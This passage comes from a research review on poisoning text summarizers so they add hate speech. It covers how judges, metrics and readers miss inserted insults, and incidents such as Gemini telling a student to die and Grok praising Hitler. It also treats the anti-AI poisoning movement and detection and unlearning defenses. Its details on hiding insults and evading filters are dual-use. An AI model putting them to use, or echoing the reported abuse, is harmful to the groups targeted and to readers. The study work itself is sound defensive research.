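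The closest test of inserted hate speech comes from research on search engines. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) inserted a random, unrelated sentence at the start of highly relevant passages, then had language models rate each passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. GPT-4o still gave 53.2% of these passages the top score and 97.9% at least a 2. The share with the top score did not fall when two sentences were inserted (55.7%). Llama 3.1 8B gave the top score to only 22.6% of passages with one inserted sentence.

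Tamber and Lin also inserted hateful sentences from a collection of machine-written hate speech into passages, and report that models generally failed to penalize them. Classifiers trained to detect the altered passages often missed them too, as did GPT-4o with more careful prompts. Part of the problem is that the judges had to rate relevance, and a passage can remain relevant to a query after someone adds abuse to it, so a high score isn't always wrong. Both judges are also old by now, and current models may do better. But a developer who asks a judge only whether a summary covers the main points could likewise get a high rating for a summary that contains abuse.

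Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) give a more general reason to ask about each quality separately in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*. In human ratings from six text-generation tasks, they found that scores on different criteria, such as fluency and relevance, were often only weakly correlated. None of the 25 automatic metrics they tested correlated well with human scores on every criterion for most tasks. A single score for overall quality can therefore hide a complete failure on one criterion.

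Checking whether each sentence has support in the source is a better way to find insults. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a study of dialogue summaries, prompts a judge to flag any sentence that contradicts the dialogue or contains new information. An invented insult counts as new information. The manual check in *Averaging Bias* suggests that such flags are often right, at least when five models agree. A developer can also ask a model directly for toxic sentences, as *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) does. However, that study's prompt tells the model to output nothing if it is unsure, which could let calmly worded insults through.

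### Averages over a whole test set

Developers usually compare average scores over a test set, which hide rare insults even if the metric scores every summary correctly. Suppose 1% of a model's summaries contain an insult and score 0.9 for toxicity, while the rest score 0.02. The average is 0.029, compared with 0.020 for a clean model. Slightly harsher wording in every summary could produce the same increase. By contrast, the share of summaries that score above 0.5 rises from zero to 1%, or 20 summaries in a test set of 2,000.

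The effect on average ROUGE is smaller still. If an insult lowers F1 from 0.40 to 0.37 in 1% of summaries, the average falls by 0.0003. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) describe the ROUGE-1 losses from their repair method as minimal, and those losses are as large as 0.006, which is 20 times that drop. They also warn that a high ROUGE score doesn't prove that a repair has worked. If the insults lowered the faithfulness scores of the same summaries from 0.95 to 0.77, average faithfulness would fall by 0.0018. If the developer instead sorted the 2,000 summaries by their most toxic sentence, the 20 with insults would be at the top of the list, as long as the classifier recognized the insults.

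## Studies of what readers notice when they skim or trust a text

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people notice a hateful sentence in an otherwise accurate AI summary. Thota and Nilizadeh used a classifier, not readers, to measure the toxicity of their poisoned models' output. Participants in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) read passages that each contained one harmful sentence, but the researchers had warned them about harmful language and asked them to look for it.

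The evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns factual errors rather than insults. An insult can get past a reader in three ways: the reader may never read the sentence, may read it without objecting, or may object without telling anyone who could fix the model. A shorter summary makes people more likely to read every sentence, but it doesn't make them report a bad one.

### Whether readers reach the last sentence

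In the toxic version of the jobs report, the insult takes up the last 30 of 70 words. If readers tend to stop early, the end is about the best place for an attacker to hide it.

In *Text Skimming*, Duggan and Payne (2009) gave students articles of about 3,000 words and only enough time to read about half. Each experiment had 32 participants. Eye-tracking showed that skimmers spent more time per word on the first half of a paragraph than on the second, with averages of 3.67 and 1.30 milliseconds per word on their first look at a paragraph. They also spent more time on paragraphs near the top of the page and on earlier pages.

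Duggan and Payne explain this pattern as satisficing, or settling for what is good enough. The reader stays with a paragraph until it offers less new information, then jumps to the next one. In a later analysis of the same eye movements, *Skim reading by satisficing*, they found that skimmers could direct their attention to the most important information. An insult at the end of a news paragraph is in the part that skimmers read least, and it adds nothing to the main story.

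But a summary is much shorter than 3,000 words, and people seem to skim short texts differently. Strukelj and Niehorster (2018), in *One page of text*, tracked the eyes of 60 people reading 146-word texts. When skimming, people took about 43% less time than in normal reading, but they spread that time almost evenly down the page. In normal reading, the time they spent per letter fell by roughly 13% between the second line and the second-to-last. Strukelj and Niehorster attribute this drop largely to people rereading the earlier lines, so it doesn't mean that they skipped the end.

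This analysis excluded the first and last lines because reading times there differed greatly from the rest. The result therefore doesn't cover the very end of a text, where an attacker would put an insult. But a 30-word insult would fill about three of the 16 lines, so most of it would fall within the lines analyzed.

In *Reading and skimming clinical information*, Soltan, Warrington and colleagues (2025) recorded 28 medical students reading patient descriptions of about 70 words, the same length as the toxic jobs report. The students read 202 words a minute when reading carefully and 471 when skimming. Their eyes paused 83 times per description when reading carefully and 38 times when skimming. If a skimmer spread those 38 pauses evenly over the jobs report, about 16 would still fall on the insult, and the skimmer would spend nearly four seconds on it.

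Someone who reads a single short summary will therefore probably see the insult. Readers are more likely to miss it in a long summary, or when they have dozens to read and little time.

Readers can look at every word and still miss the meaning. Strukelj and Niehorster asked five comprehension questions about each text, and skimmers answered about 0.7 fewer correctly than normal readers. People told to look for spelling mistakes did just as badly, although they spent longer on the text than normal readers. An editor proofreading AI summaries for typos might look at every word of a demeaning sentence and absorb little of it.

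### Reading a false sentence without objecting

Soltan and colleagues also gave 20 medical students a mixture of true and false medical statements, without asking them to judge which were true. When the students read carefully, they spent 2.1 seconds rereading the false statements and 1.7 seconds rereading the true ones. When they skimmed, they spent 0.53 and 0.45 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. They still spent 16% longer rereading false statements when skimming, compared with 24% longer when reading carefully, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger study might find a small effect. In both kinds of reading, the students' first pass over a sentence took about the same time whether it was true or false, so any extra attention to false statements came in rereading, which the students did very little of when skimming.

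Skimming may also make people more willing to accept statements about what they read. In Duggan and Payne's first experiment, skimmers were more likely to answer "true" to both true and false statements about the article than people who had read half of it at normal speed. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the other group had more reason to doubt statements about the half they hadn't read.

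Careful readers can also miss a false detail if it fits its surroundings. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", even if they know that the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports four experiments on it with 914 people in total.

In the first experiment, 98 students answered 40 questions, half of which contained an error of this kind. The instructions warned that some questions might be unanswerable, and every question offered the choice "can't say". The students still answered 49% of the flawed questions as if nothing were wrong. They chose "can't say" for 39% of the flawed questions and 11% of the sound ones. Not knowing the answer probably explains some of the misses, since a separate group of students could supply the correct name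 or term only about 70% of the time. Lack of effort seems to explain little, because offering money for correct answers in later experiments reduced the illusion only slightly.

Speckmann and Unkelbach also review the original study, by Erickson and Mattson, in which people who knew the facts still fell for 52.3% of the flawed questions. The rate dropped to 26.5% when the sentence began with the wrong name and people had to judge it true or false. When the wrong name had no connection to the story, as with Nixon, the illusion disappeared.

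These results apply most directly to Thota and Nilizadeh's factual attack, which changed a single detail in each summary. A whole-sentence insult is harder to overlook, unless it matches what the reader already expects. Someone who half believes a stereotype about the unemployed may accept the claim about lazy minorities, while another reader finds it obviously out of place.

A claim's wording can make it easier to accept. *The “exaptation” of linguistic implicit strategies* argues that people readily notice a doubtful claim when a sentence states it, but may miss it when the sentence takes it for granted. The poisoned jobs report takes two claims for granted. It introduces the insult with "we all know", as if everyone knew there was a hidden reason, and then uses a single adjective to call the groups lazy while explaining the unemployment figures.

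Brain recordings provide some evidence that people can read an error without registering it. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) reports on 27 people who read AI-generated text while researchers recorded the electrical activity of their brains. Their brains responded differently to false words than to accurate ones only when they recognized the error. Eye-tracking alone therefore can't show that a reader noticed a problem, because a reader may look at a false word and still accept it.

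### How well people judge AI answers

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how people judge errors in AI answers. In the study, 560 US adults each rated the accuracy of nine answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Three were accurate, three subtly false and three grossly false. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and a third ran the searches themselves.

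| Group | Accurate answers | Subtly false answers | Grossly false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participants searched | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Even though their whole task was to judge accuracy, people without search results rated subtly false answers only about a third of a point below accurate ones. When people had search results, which contained a correct answer about nine times in ten, they still rated subtly false answers above the midpoint of 3. Like average toxicity scores, these averages can't be converted into a detection rate.

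The study left out polarizing topics such as politics and religion, so it can't show how people would rate a prejudiced claim. The results do suggest that checking answers can hurt the company that offers the system, since both groups with search results rated the AI lower overall (3.34 and 3.33) than the group that saw only the answers (3.55).

Expertise gives readers only limited help in spotting errors. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a finding that medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with 55% accuracy, and with 44.2% accuracy in complex cases. Practicing doctors also missed many errors in a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors.

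The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by Epocrates, and 13 to 15 physicians did not adequately address the errors. If both ranges describe results for individual drafts, at least four physicians per draft edited the text but left the error in. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error.

The simulation resembles the work of an editor who approves AI summaries before publication. It suggests that human reviewers do not reliably catch plausible mistakes, even when they know the subject and have a professional duty to check. The mistakes were medical errors, however, and a physician who missed one might well have noticed a slur.

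An accurate opening could plausibly make readers trust the end of a summary more, which would help an attacker, but none of these experiments tested this. Nahar and colleagues' participants rated each answer as a whole, and the physicians' results don't separate errors by position. A direct test would place the same false sentence at the beginning of some summaries and at the end of others.

### How often people open the source

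Few people seem to check an AI summary against its sources in everyday use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google places above many search results. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits to these pages.

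They also clicked on ordinary search results less often when an Overview appeared (8% of visits, compared with 15%) and ended their browsing session more often (26%, compared with 16%). The differences remained after the researchers accounted for individual habits and the form of the query, but the study can't prove that the Overviews caused them. The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted clicks only on the first three cited sources. They also collected the search pages in April, after the browsing, and some Overviews may have changed by then.

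Readers can recognize crude abuse without checking the source, but the source matters more when a summary states a demeaning claim calmly, as if reporting a finding. Anyone who opened the story behind the poisoned jobs report would find the true reason for the fall in unemployment. A reader who didn't open it might believe the false explanation, or find it offensive but blame the newspaper.

### Why a crude insult may stand out

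The evidence so far mostly concerns errors that fit their context, which crude insults usually don't. Slurs and taboo words tend to draw attention, and an accurate news summary makes them more conspicuous. *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks* describes an early experiment in which skimmers read about two and a half times faster than normal readers but still looked longer at rare words than at common ones. A slur in a summary of economic news would be rare and unexpected. People also notice the error in the Moses illusion when the name is Nixon's, which suggests that they notice intrusions unrelated to the subject.

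A crude insult is also the kind of clue people say they use to spot AI errors. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered AI hallucinations, and 58% of those named poor content quality as the main sign. An insult in a professional summary would look like poor quality to almost anyone, but a fluent sentence with a mild stereotype might not.

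Findings on skimming and the Moses illusion therefore apply better to mild stereotypes than to slurs. Many of Thota and Nilizadeh's toxic training summaries were probably cruder than the jobs-report example, and if a poisoned model wrote the same way, readers would probably notice many of its insults. The bias attack makes small edits, so each summary may look reasonable on its own, and a reader might have to compare many to see the pattern.

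### Objections that never reach the developer

A reader who notices an insult may simply close the page. None of these studies measures how often people report offensive AI output, but a simple calculation shows why the reporting rate matters. The chance that one reader's encounter with an insult leads to a report is:

P(report) = P(reads the sentence) × P(objects after reading) × P(reports after objecting)

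A widely noticed insult could still produce few complaints. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 90% of a text's readers see the insult, half of those object, and 2% of those who object report it. Then 0.9% of readers would report it, or about one in 110. If every reader saw the insult and objected, the number of reports would only about double, but raising the reporting rate from 2% to 20% would multiply it by ten.

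People who don't realize that an AI wrote a search summary may mistake an insult in it for a quotation from a website, and so have no reason to report the model. In an experiment described in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 20% of participants gave the wrong answer when asked whether their search page had included an AI summary. The label was in fairly small type, and the researchers suggest that some people read the summary without realizing that an AI had written it.

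Surveys of users can't fill the gap either, because people can't recall errors they missed. In the hallucination survey, 14% of participants weren't sure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

People can also correct or discard a bad output without reporting it. A physician who deletes an insult from a draft protects the patient, but the model may write the same insult for someone else. Many outputs may have no reader, because software stores them or passes them to another program. No one can complain about an insult in a stored summary until someone opens it, which may be after the developer has replaced the model that wrote it.

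*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City used 19.4% of the replies AI drafted for them. The software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that never received a response. The professionals may have read some of the drafts they didn't use, so the 19.4% figure doesn't show how many went unread.

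These figures come from audit logs, which record what staff do in the patient records system. A developer could use similar logs to look for outputs that people delete or heavily edit, without waiting for complaints. But when people leave about four in five drafts unused, a few rejected because of an insult would be hard to find unless the developer also searched the discarded text for toxicity.

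## Incidents in deployed systems and what caused them

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly traced a hateful sentence in otherwise sound AI output to deliberately poisoned training data, although deployed systems have produced hateful text and activists have openly tried to poison training data. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because outsiders can rarely distinguish poisoning from other causes and can examine only the cases that somebody noticed.

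### Hateful output from well-known systems

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Users soon had it praising Hitler and insulting women and minorities. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) reports that Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours, and cites the case as an example of data poisoning by trolls. The case counts as data poisoning only if Tay learned from its conversations. Tay wrote some of its worst posts because users told it to repeat what they wrote, which requires no learning. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but never explained in detail how the attack worked.

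An incident on Instagram in October 2023 looks more like the poisoned jobs report. Some users' profiles combined the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and an Arabic phrase meaning "praise be to God". Instagram's automatic translation turned this into an English sentence about Palestinian terrorists fighting for their freedom. A user demonstrated the error in a TikTok video, and news coverage followed. Instagram's owner, Meta, apologized and said it had fixed a brief problem, but it didn't say when the problem began or what caused it.

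Wang and colleagues built poisoned translators that behaved in much the same way, adding an insult beside a chosen name. But a translator can also do this without an attacker. If news articles in its training data often mention Palestinians and terrorism together, "terrorist" may become a likely output for short, unusual inputs. Researchers have measured added toxicity in translation systems that nobody is known to have poisoned. An association learned from ordinary training data therefore seems a likelier cause than poisoning, though Meta has published nothing that would settle the question.

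In November 2024, a graduate student in Michigan was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the problems of older adults. After a series of ordinary answers, Gemini called the student a burden on society and told them to die. The student took the story to the press, and the conversation became public. Google called the message nonsensical, said it broke the company's policies and promised to prevent similar ones, but didn't identify a cause. A single abusive message could be a very rare error that involved no attack. If one reply in a hundred million went wrong like this, a service that wrote a billion replies a month would produce about ten such messages each month.

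The companies have given fuller explanations for two incidents with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users on X asked it about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Its replies were public, so users noticed quickly, and the remarks stopped within hours. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. It then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

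In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and said the underlying language model was not at fault. It said the update had made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones. If so, the hateful remarks came from an instruction combined with text in the model's input. xAI's explanation is plausible, but no outside investigator has published a check of it.

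### The movement to poison AI systems

By 2026, activists were openly trying to damage AI systems by feeding them false text. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) describes their goal as making future models less useful. An article in Stuff (2026) compares data poisoning to civil disobedience and to workplace sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls.

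Poison Fountain, one of the best-known projects, offers website owners links to faulty material that they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers (programs that download web pages automatically) to collect. The stated aim on its website is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to Landymore (2026) in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. A project insider described the material as code containing logic errors and other bugs, so it doesn't seem to be meant to include hate speech.

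*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities. In communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, data poisoning made up only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions that people discussed or reported. Image cloaking, which alters artwork to interfere with models trained on it, was much more common. In Poison Fountain's own community, the developer wrote 53.6% of the posts with a known author.

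About 30% of posts in the same communities were toxic, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. But the people who posted about anti-AI actions were mostly not the ones posting abuse, and they were less likely than others to post toxic content after the researchers adjusted for how much people posted and in which community. These findings give little reason to expect the movement to poison training data with much hateful text, although someone with other aims could use similar channels to do so.

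### How a false death report reached a search summary

The movement's most visible success came in June 2026, when the search engine DuckDuckGo told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) traces the story to a Reddit community created in January that had 46,000 followers by August. One of its posts claimed that Trump had died on June 7 after Vice President JD Vance bit him, and that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had said the bite would give him superpowers.

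DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above the search results, repeated the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to *Incident 1644* in the AI Incident Database. The *Tom's Guide* article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* credits the news site Futurism with first reporting the error. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". It fixed the result and planned further updates. The published accounts don't include the date the answer first appeared. If the hoax began on the supposed date of death, the answer was online for at most 18 days before the news coverage of June 25.

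Published accounts disagree about the cause. AdNews reports that DuckDuckGo's language model "absorbed and regurgitated" the story, which suggests that training was the cause. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, gives the cause as "poisoned training or input data". Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes the answer partly to an AI combining its sources badly and partly to the coordinated campaign.

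The evidence strongly suggests that the false answer came from retrieved text. DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that Search Assist scans the web and writes an answer from what it finds, with links to one or two sources. One fake article in the search results could therefore have been enough. The dates also make training an unlikely source. Dellinger lists the outside models that DuckDuckGo's AI products use, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and gpt-oss-120b. Both were released in 2025, so neither could have learned about a June 2026 hoax during training. DuckDuckGo hasn't said which model wrote the answer, but any of them could have written it with the fake article in its input.

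A false page can affect a search summary as soon as the system finds it, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until a developer trains a model on it. After that, removing the original post won't change the model.

The same hoax could still take both routes. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the community because its posts were clearly satire. Crawlers may therefore collect the rabies story for a future model's training data, which would also contain far more text reporting that Trump was alive after June 7.

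News reports also call a campaign "data poisoning" when it is unclear how its text reached the chatbots. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) reports that analysts at NewsGuard found that Pravda, a Russian network of websites, was influencing popular chatbots with large volumes of pro-Russian text. The chatbots may have picked up its stories through web search rather than training. These stories are propaganda rather than hate speech, but a campaign to demean a group could work the same way.

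### What has reached training data

Zhang and colleagues looked for output from anti-AI tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to build training sets. They downloaded the archived pages and counted only those that contained a tool's output. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that people had disclosed on Reddit. Poison Fountain produced 14 of them. Nepenthes, a tarpit that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, produced 495, and a tarpit that a blogger had built produced the other 55.

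To reach a model, a stored page also has to survive the developer's cleaning. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HalfLife to estimate how much planted text does so. Zhang and colleagues ran the tools' output through cleaning procedures that developers have published:

- Poison Fountain's code passed 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub, although two thirds of the code samples that the researchers checked by hand contained errors.
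- Its prose passed between 0.1% and 50.8% of the time, depending on the procedure.

The filters removed documents because of their format rather than their false statements, so subtle factual poison could get past them. The study didn't test hateful text, and toxicity filters use different features, so the result doesn't show that hateful text would pass too.

The researchers then searched part of FineWeb, a released training set built from Common Crawl, and found one page from Nepenthes among more than 443 million documents. The page's scrambled text included a phrase about "the Red Sox against the Dutch". FineWeb's data ends in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so the search cannot show whether Poison Fountain's output has entered newer training sets.

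One page of scrambled text is very different from the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which all taught the same response to the same trigger. Zhang and colleagues showed that output from anti-AI tools can reach a real training set. They didn't train any models on the material they collected, so they didn't show that such output has changed what any model writes.

### Why outsiders can rarely establish the cause

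A user who sees an insult in a summary usually can't see the system prompt, everything the system retrieved or the training data. Poisoning, a changed instruction, a retrieved page and an ordinary error can all produce the same sentence. The pattern of failures gives clues to the cause, but each clue has other possible explanations.

| What an outsider sees | Cause it suggests | Another possible explanation |
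|---|---|---|
| The same off-topic remark appears in many unrelated answers, then stops | A changed instruction | The company switched to a faulty model and then switched back |
| The answer cites a page that makes the same claim | Retrieved text | The model already held the false belief and cited a page that agreed with it |
| An insult appears once and nobody can reproduce it | An ordinary error | The insult needs a trigger that the testers left out |
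| An insult keeps appearing beside one name with web search switched off | Poisoned training data | The model learned the association from ordinary text, or the system prompt contains it |

Probability theory shows how little one sentence can reveal. For two competing causes:

odds after seeing the sentence = odds before × P(sentence if poisoned) ÷ P(sentence if the other cause is true)

Suppose an investigator of the Instagram case initially thinks an ordinary association is 50 times as likely as poisoning. Suppose also that poisoning would be twice as likely to produce that exact translation. The odds would still be 25 to 1 against poisoning. These numbers are invented, but they show why a sentence that looks like the result of an attack isn't enough to prove that an attack happened.

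Even the training data may not show whether poisoning caused an incident. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that poisoned data is hard to distinguish from a noisy collection of text or from poor training. It describes measuring the damage by comparing the poisoned model with a similar model trained without poisoned data. Outsiders almost never have that second model, and training one would be very expensive for a large system.

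The blog post *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes Chinese gambling phrases that appeared in ChatGPT conversations and in programming tools. Researchers have also found suspicious concentrations of spam in language models' vocabularies, the lists of tokens that the models can read and write. Spammers could have posted such phrases to attract customers, without thinking about AI training. Pinheiro acknowledges that the findings don't establish a common cause or a coordinated attack.

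Tracing a particular source is difficult too. Zhang and colleagues note that operators of commercial crawlers, including AI companies, don't publish what they collect. Poison Fountain also generates new text for every request, so a developer can't find its output by searching for copies of a known document. The researchers identified it from crawl records, which list the web address each page came from.

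A quick fix doesn't show whether an instruction or training caused the problem. A company can remove a bad instruction within hours, but it can also block a phrase that the model learned in training, leaving the learned behavior in place. The model's own explanation is weak evidence too. In May 2025, Grok told some users that its creators had instructed it to discuss white genocide. xAI's later account supported the idea that an instruction was responsible, but a language model can also invent a reason for its behavior. A dated record of the system prompt, the retrieved pages and the model version behind the answer would be better evidence, but the company usually holds those records.

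### Why known incidents can't show how common the problem is

An insult that readers miss or don't report never becomes a public incident. Ten known cases could represent 1,000 actual ones if 1% became public, or 100,000 if only 0.01% did. Nobody knows the real share, and incident databases can't supply it because they mostly collect cases already in the news. According to the AI Incident Database, a new incident must have been reported elsewhere, although the database accepts unpublished variants of incidents already listed. Its entry on the rabies story is based on three articles.

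The known incidents were also unusually easy to notice. Tay and Grok posted in public, and anyone could check that Trump was alive. Gemini addressed its abuse to the person reading. The Instagram users saw the word "terrorist" in translations of their own profiles and knew they hadn't written it. A mild stereotype in a summary that only one person reads would be much less likely to make the news.

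The known poisoning attempts are just as selective a sample, because activists often advertise what they are doing, while an attacker who wanted a model to demean a group without being caught would have good reason to hide it. Even for anti-AI tools, public posts revealed only a small part of the output. Zhang and colleagues checked two other sites run by the developer of a tarpit called Iocaine and found 4,353 more distinct documents in Common Crawl. These made up 88.5% of all the tool output they found there, and no Reddit post in their data had disclosed either site.

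## Tests of methods that look for poison in training data and models

The public record rarely shows whether someone poisoned a model, but a developer who has the training data or the model can look for poison directly. In June 2026, Thota and Nilizadeh published tests of two methods, one for datasets and one for finished models. The first found most of the toxic pairs they had planted, although a simpler screen might find more. The second separated every poisoned summarizer from every clean one, but its score depends heavily on how closely a model follows the opening of an article, and a clean model can do that too. Other researchers have built backdoor detectors, which seem to work best when the trigger always produces the same output.

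### Ranking training pairs by influence

A developer who has the fine-tuning data trains a model on all of it, including the poison. The developer then computes an influence score for every training pair, using the same formula that guided the 2024 attack, and averages it over 1,000 clean validation documents. The method keeps the 20% of pairs with the largest scores, positive or negative, because a pair that conflicts with the rest of the data should change the model unusually strongly.

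A high score doesn't prove that a pair is poisoned, so the method also checks the content of the pairs it keeps, for example with a guard model that flags toxic summaries of neutral sources. A separate bias check counts the negative descriptions near each group and flags a summary if the highest and lowest counts differ too much. If this check compares only the groups that the summary mentions, it would give the jobs-report insult a score of zero, because the insult calls both groups lazy.

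When toxic summaries made up 10% of the data, 76% to 83% of them were in the top 20% by influence, depending on the model. After the content checks, 91% to 96% of the flagged pairs were poisoned (precision), and the method flagged 89% to 94% of the poisoned pairs (recall).

These recall figures probably measure the share of poisoned pairs found within the top 20% that the method checks. They can't measure the share found among all poisoned pairs, because the method can't find more poison than that group contains. If so, it found about 78% of all poisoned pairs in the best case (0.83 × 0.94) and 68% in the worst (0.76 × 0.89). In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with 1,000 poisoned, the best result would miss about 220.

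For toxic text, a developer might do better without the influence ranking. If the guard model checked all 10,000 summaries and caught toxic ones outside the top 20% as reliably as those inside, it would find about 940 of the 1,000 toxic summaries instead of 780. At the same rate of false alarms, it would also flag about 250 of the 9,000 clean pairs instead of about 30, but losing that many should do little damage. The study doesn't report this comparison. The ranking should be more useful against the factual attack, since many clean reference summaries also contain unsupported details and a content check alone would flag them.

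The standard attack is also easier for this defense to catch because it concentrates the poison in high-influence pairs. In a harder test, the researchers spread the poison over pairs of high, medium and low influence. Recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8% and precision from 89.2% to 84.6%. If the poison had stayed evenly spread after training, only about a fifth of it would have been in the top 20%, and the method would have found about 15% of all the poison. It probably found more, since rewriting a summary can raise its influence, but the paper doesn't report how much of the poison reached the top 20% in this test.

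Missing some low-influence poisoned pairs may not matter much, because a pair that barely changed the model does little harm. But the test casts doubt on the paper's suggestion that developers without clean validation data could use low-influence training pairs instead, because some of those pairs would be poisoned after an attack like this one.

A related method starts from a known bad output. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* describes altering an affected test example and looking for training examples whose influence on it then drops sharply. Removing those examples and retraining worked against three attacks on image models. A version for text might let a developer trace an insult a reader reported, but these experiments don't show that it would work.

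### Removing what the model learned

Once Thota and Nilizadeh's method has flagged the suspicious pairs, it tries to reverse their effect without retraining the model. Removing the effect of chosen training examples in this way is called unlearning. The method used here, gradient ascent, updates the model as follows:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α Σᵢ ∇L(i)

θₜ stands for the model's parameters after t steps, ∇L(i) is the gradient of the loss on flagged pair i, and α, set to 0.00001, controls the size of each step. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient, which lowers the loss. Gradient ascent adds it, so the model gives the flagged summaries a lower probability.

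The loss has no upper limit, and raising it too far would leave the model unable to write usable text. The researchers therefore took at most 50 steps and checked ROUGE-1 on 500 clean documents after every ten. If the score fell below 95% of its original value, they went back to the previous version of the model. The method also penalizes the whole altered summary, so on the jobs-report pair it would make the two accurate opening sentences less likely along with the insult.

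Across the nine models, gradient ascent had a recovery rate of 85.6% to 88.1% for toxic attacks. Recovery means that the repaired model no longer shows the planted behavior on new documents. The number of remaining insults depends on how often the model wrote them before the repair, which the study doesn't report. If half of its summaries were toxic and the repair fixed 87% of those, 65 of every 1,000 summaries would still be toxic.

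The study used Llama Guard both to choose which pairs to unlearn and to judge the result, so an insult that Llama Guard doesn't recognize could escape the repair and go uncounted afterward. Extractiveness is a more independent check. After the repair, it returned to 0.62–0.74, close to the clean models' range.

The table compares gradient ascent with other repairs at a poisoning rate of 10%, averaged over all nine models and six datasets.

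| Repair | Recovery from toxic attack | Change in ROUGE-1 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete poisoned pairs and retrain | 100% | 0.000 | 18 |
| Gradient ascent | 86.9% | −0.004 | 14 |
| Train on separate parts of the data and retrain the affected parts | 78.3% | −0.010 | 22 |
| Remove the 5% of neurons most tied to the flagged pairs | 71.9% | −0.017 | 8 |
| Unlearning with a different influence estimate | 69.7% | −0.012 | 35 |
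| Limit how much any one example can change the model | 60.8% | −0.013 | 25 |

Retraining worked best and took 18 minutes, compared with 14 for gradient ascent. Computing the influence scores takes another 14 minutes, which brings the full gradient ascent procedure to 28. A developer who found the poison with a guard model could skip the scores and retrain, adding only the time the guard model takes. For these small models, I would retrain. Gradient ascent saves more time on larger models, where the researchers report about three hours for the influence scores and then about 8 minutes for each round of unlearning, compared with several hours for each retraining.

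Retraining removes all the planted behavior only if the developer finds enough of the poison. In the example above, deleting 780 of the 1,000 poisoned pairs would leave about 2.4% of the dataset poisoned. The study describes its retraining baseline as deleting the detected pairs, yet it reports 100% recovery. Either the remaining poison had no measurable effect, or the researchers deleted all the poisoned pairs.

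Other research suggests that leftover poison can still do harm. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when 1% of the training data had been manipulated, deleting 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining didn't remove the harm. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) likewise warn that unidentified poison can put a backdoor back into the retrained model. Leftover poison may matter less when the poisoning is toxic and trigger-free, since the 2024 summarization study reported toxic output only at poisoning rates of 15% and above. A backdoor can need far fewer examples, so finding most of them may not be enough.

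However, gradient ascent does not always remove poison. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods and gave each one the complete list of poisoned examples. None worked as well across the attacks as retraining without those examples. Gradient ascent removed some kinds of poison from an image classifier but failed on a GPT-2 model that classified film reviews.

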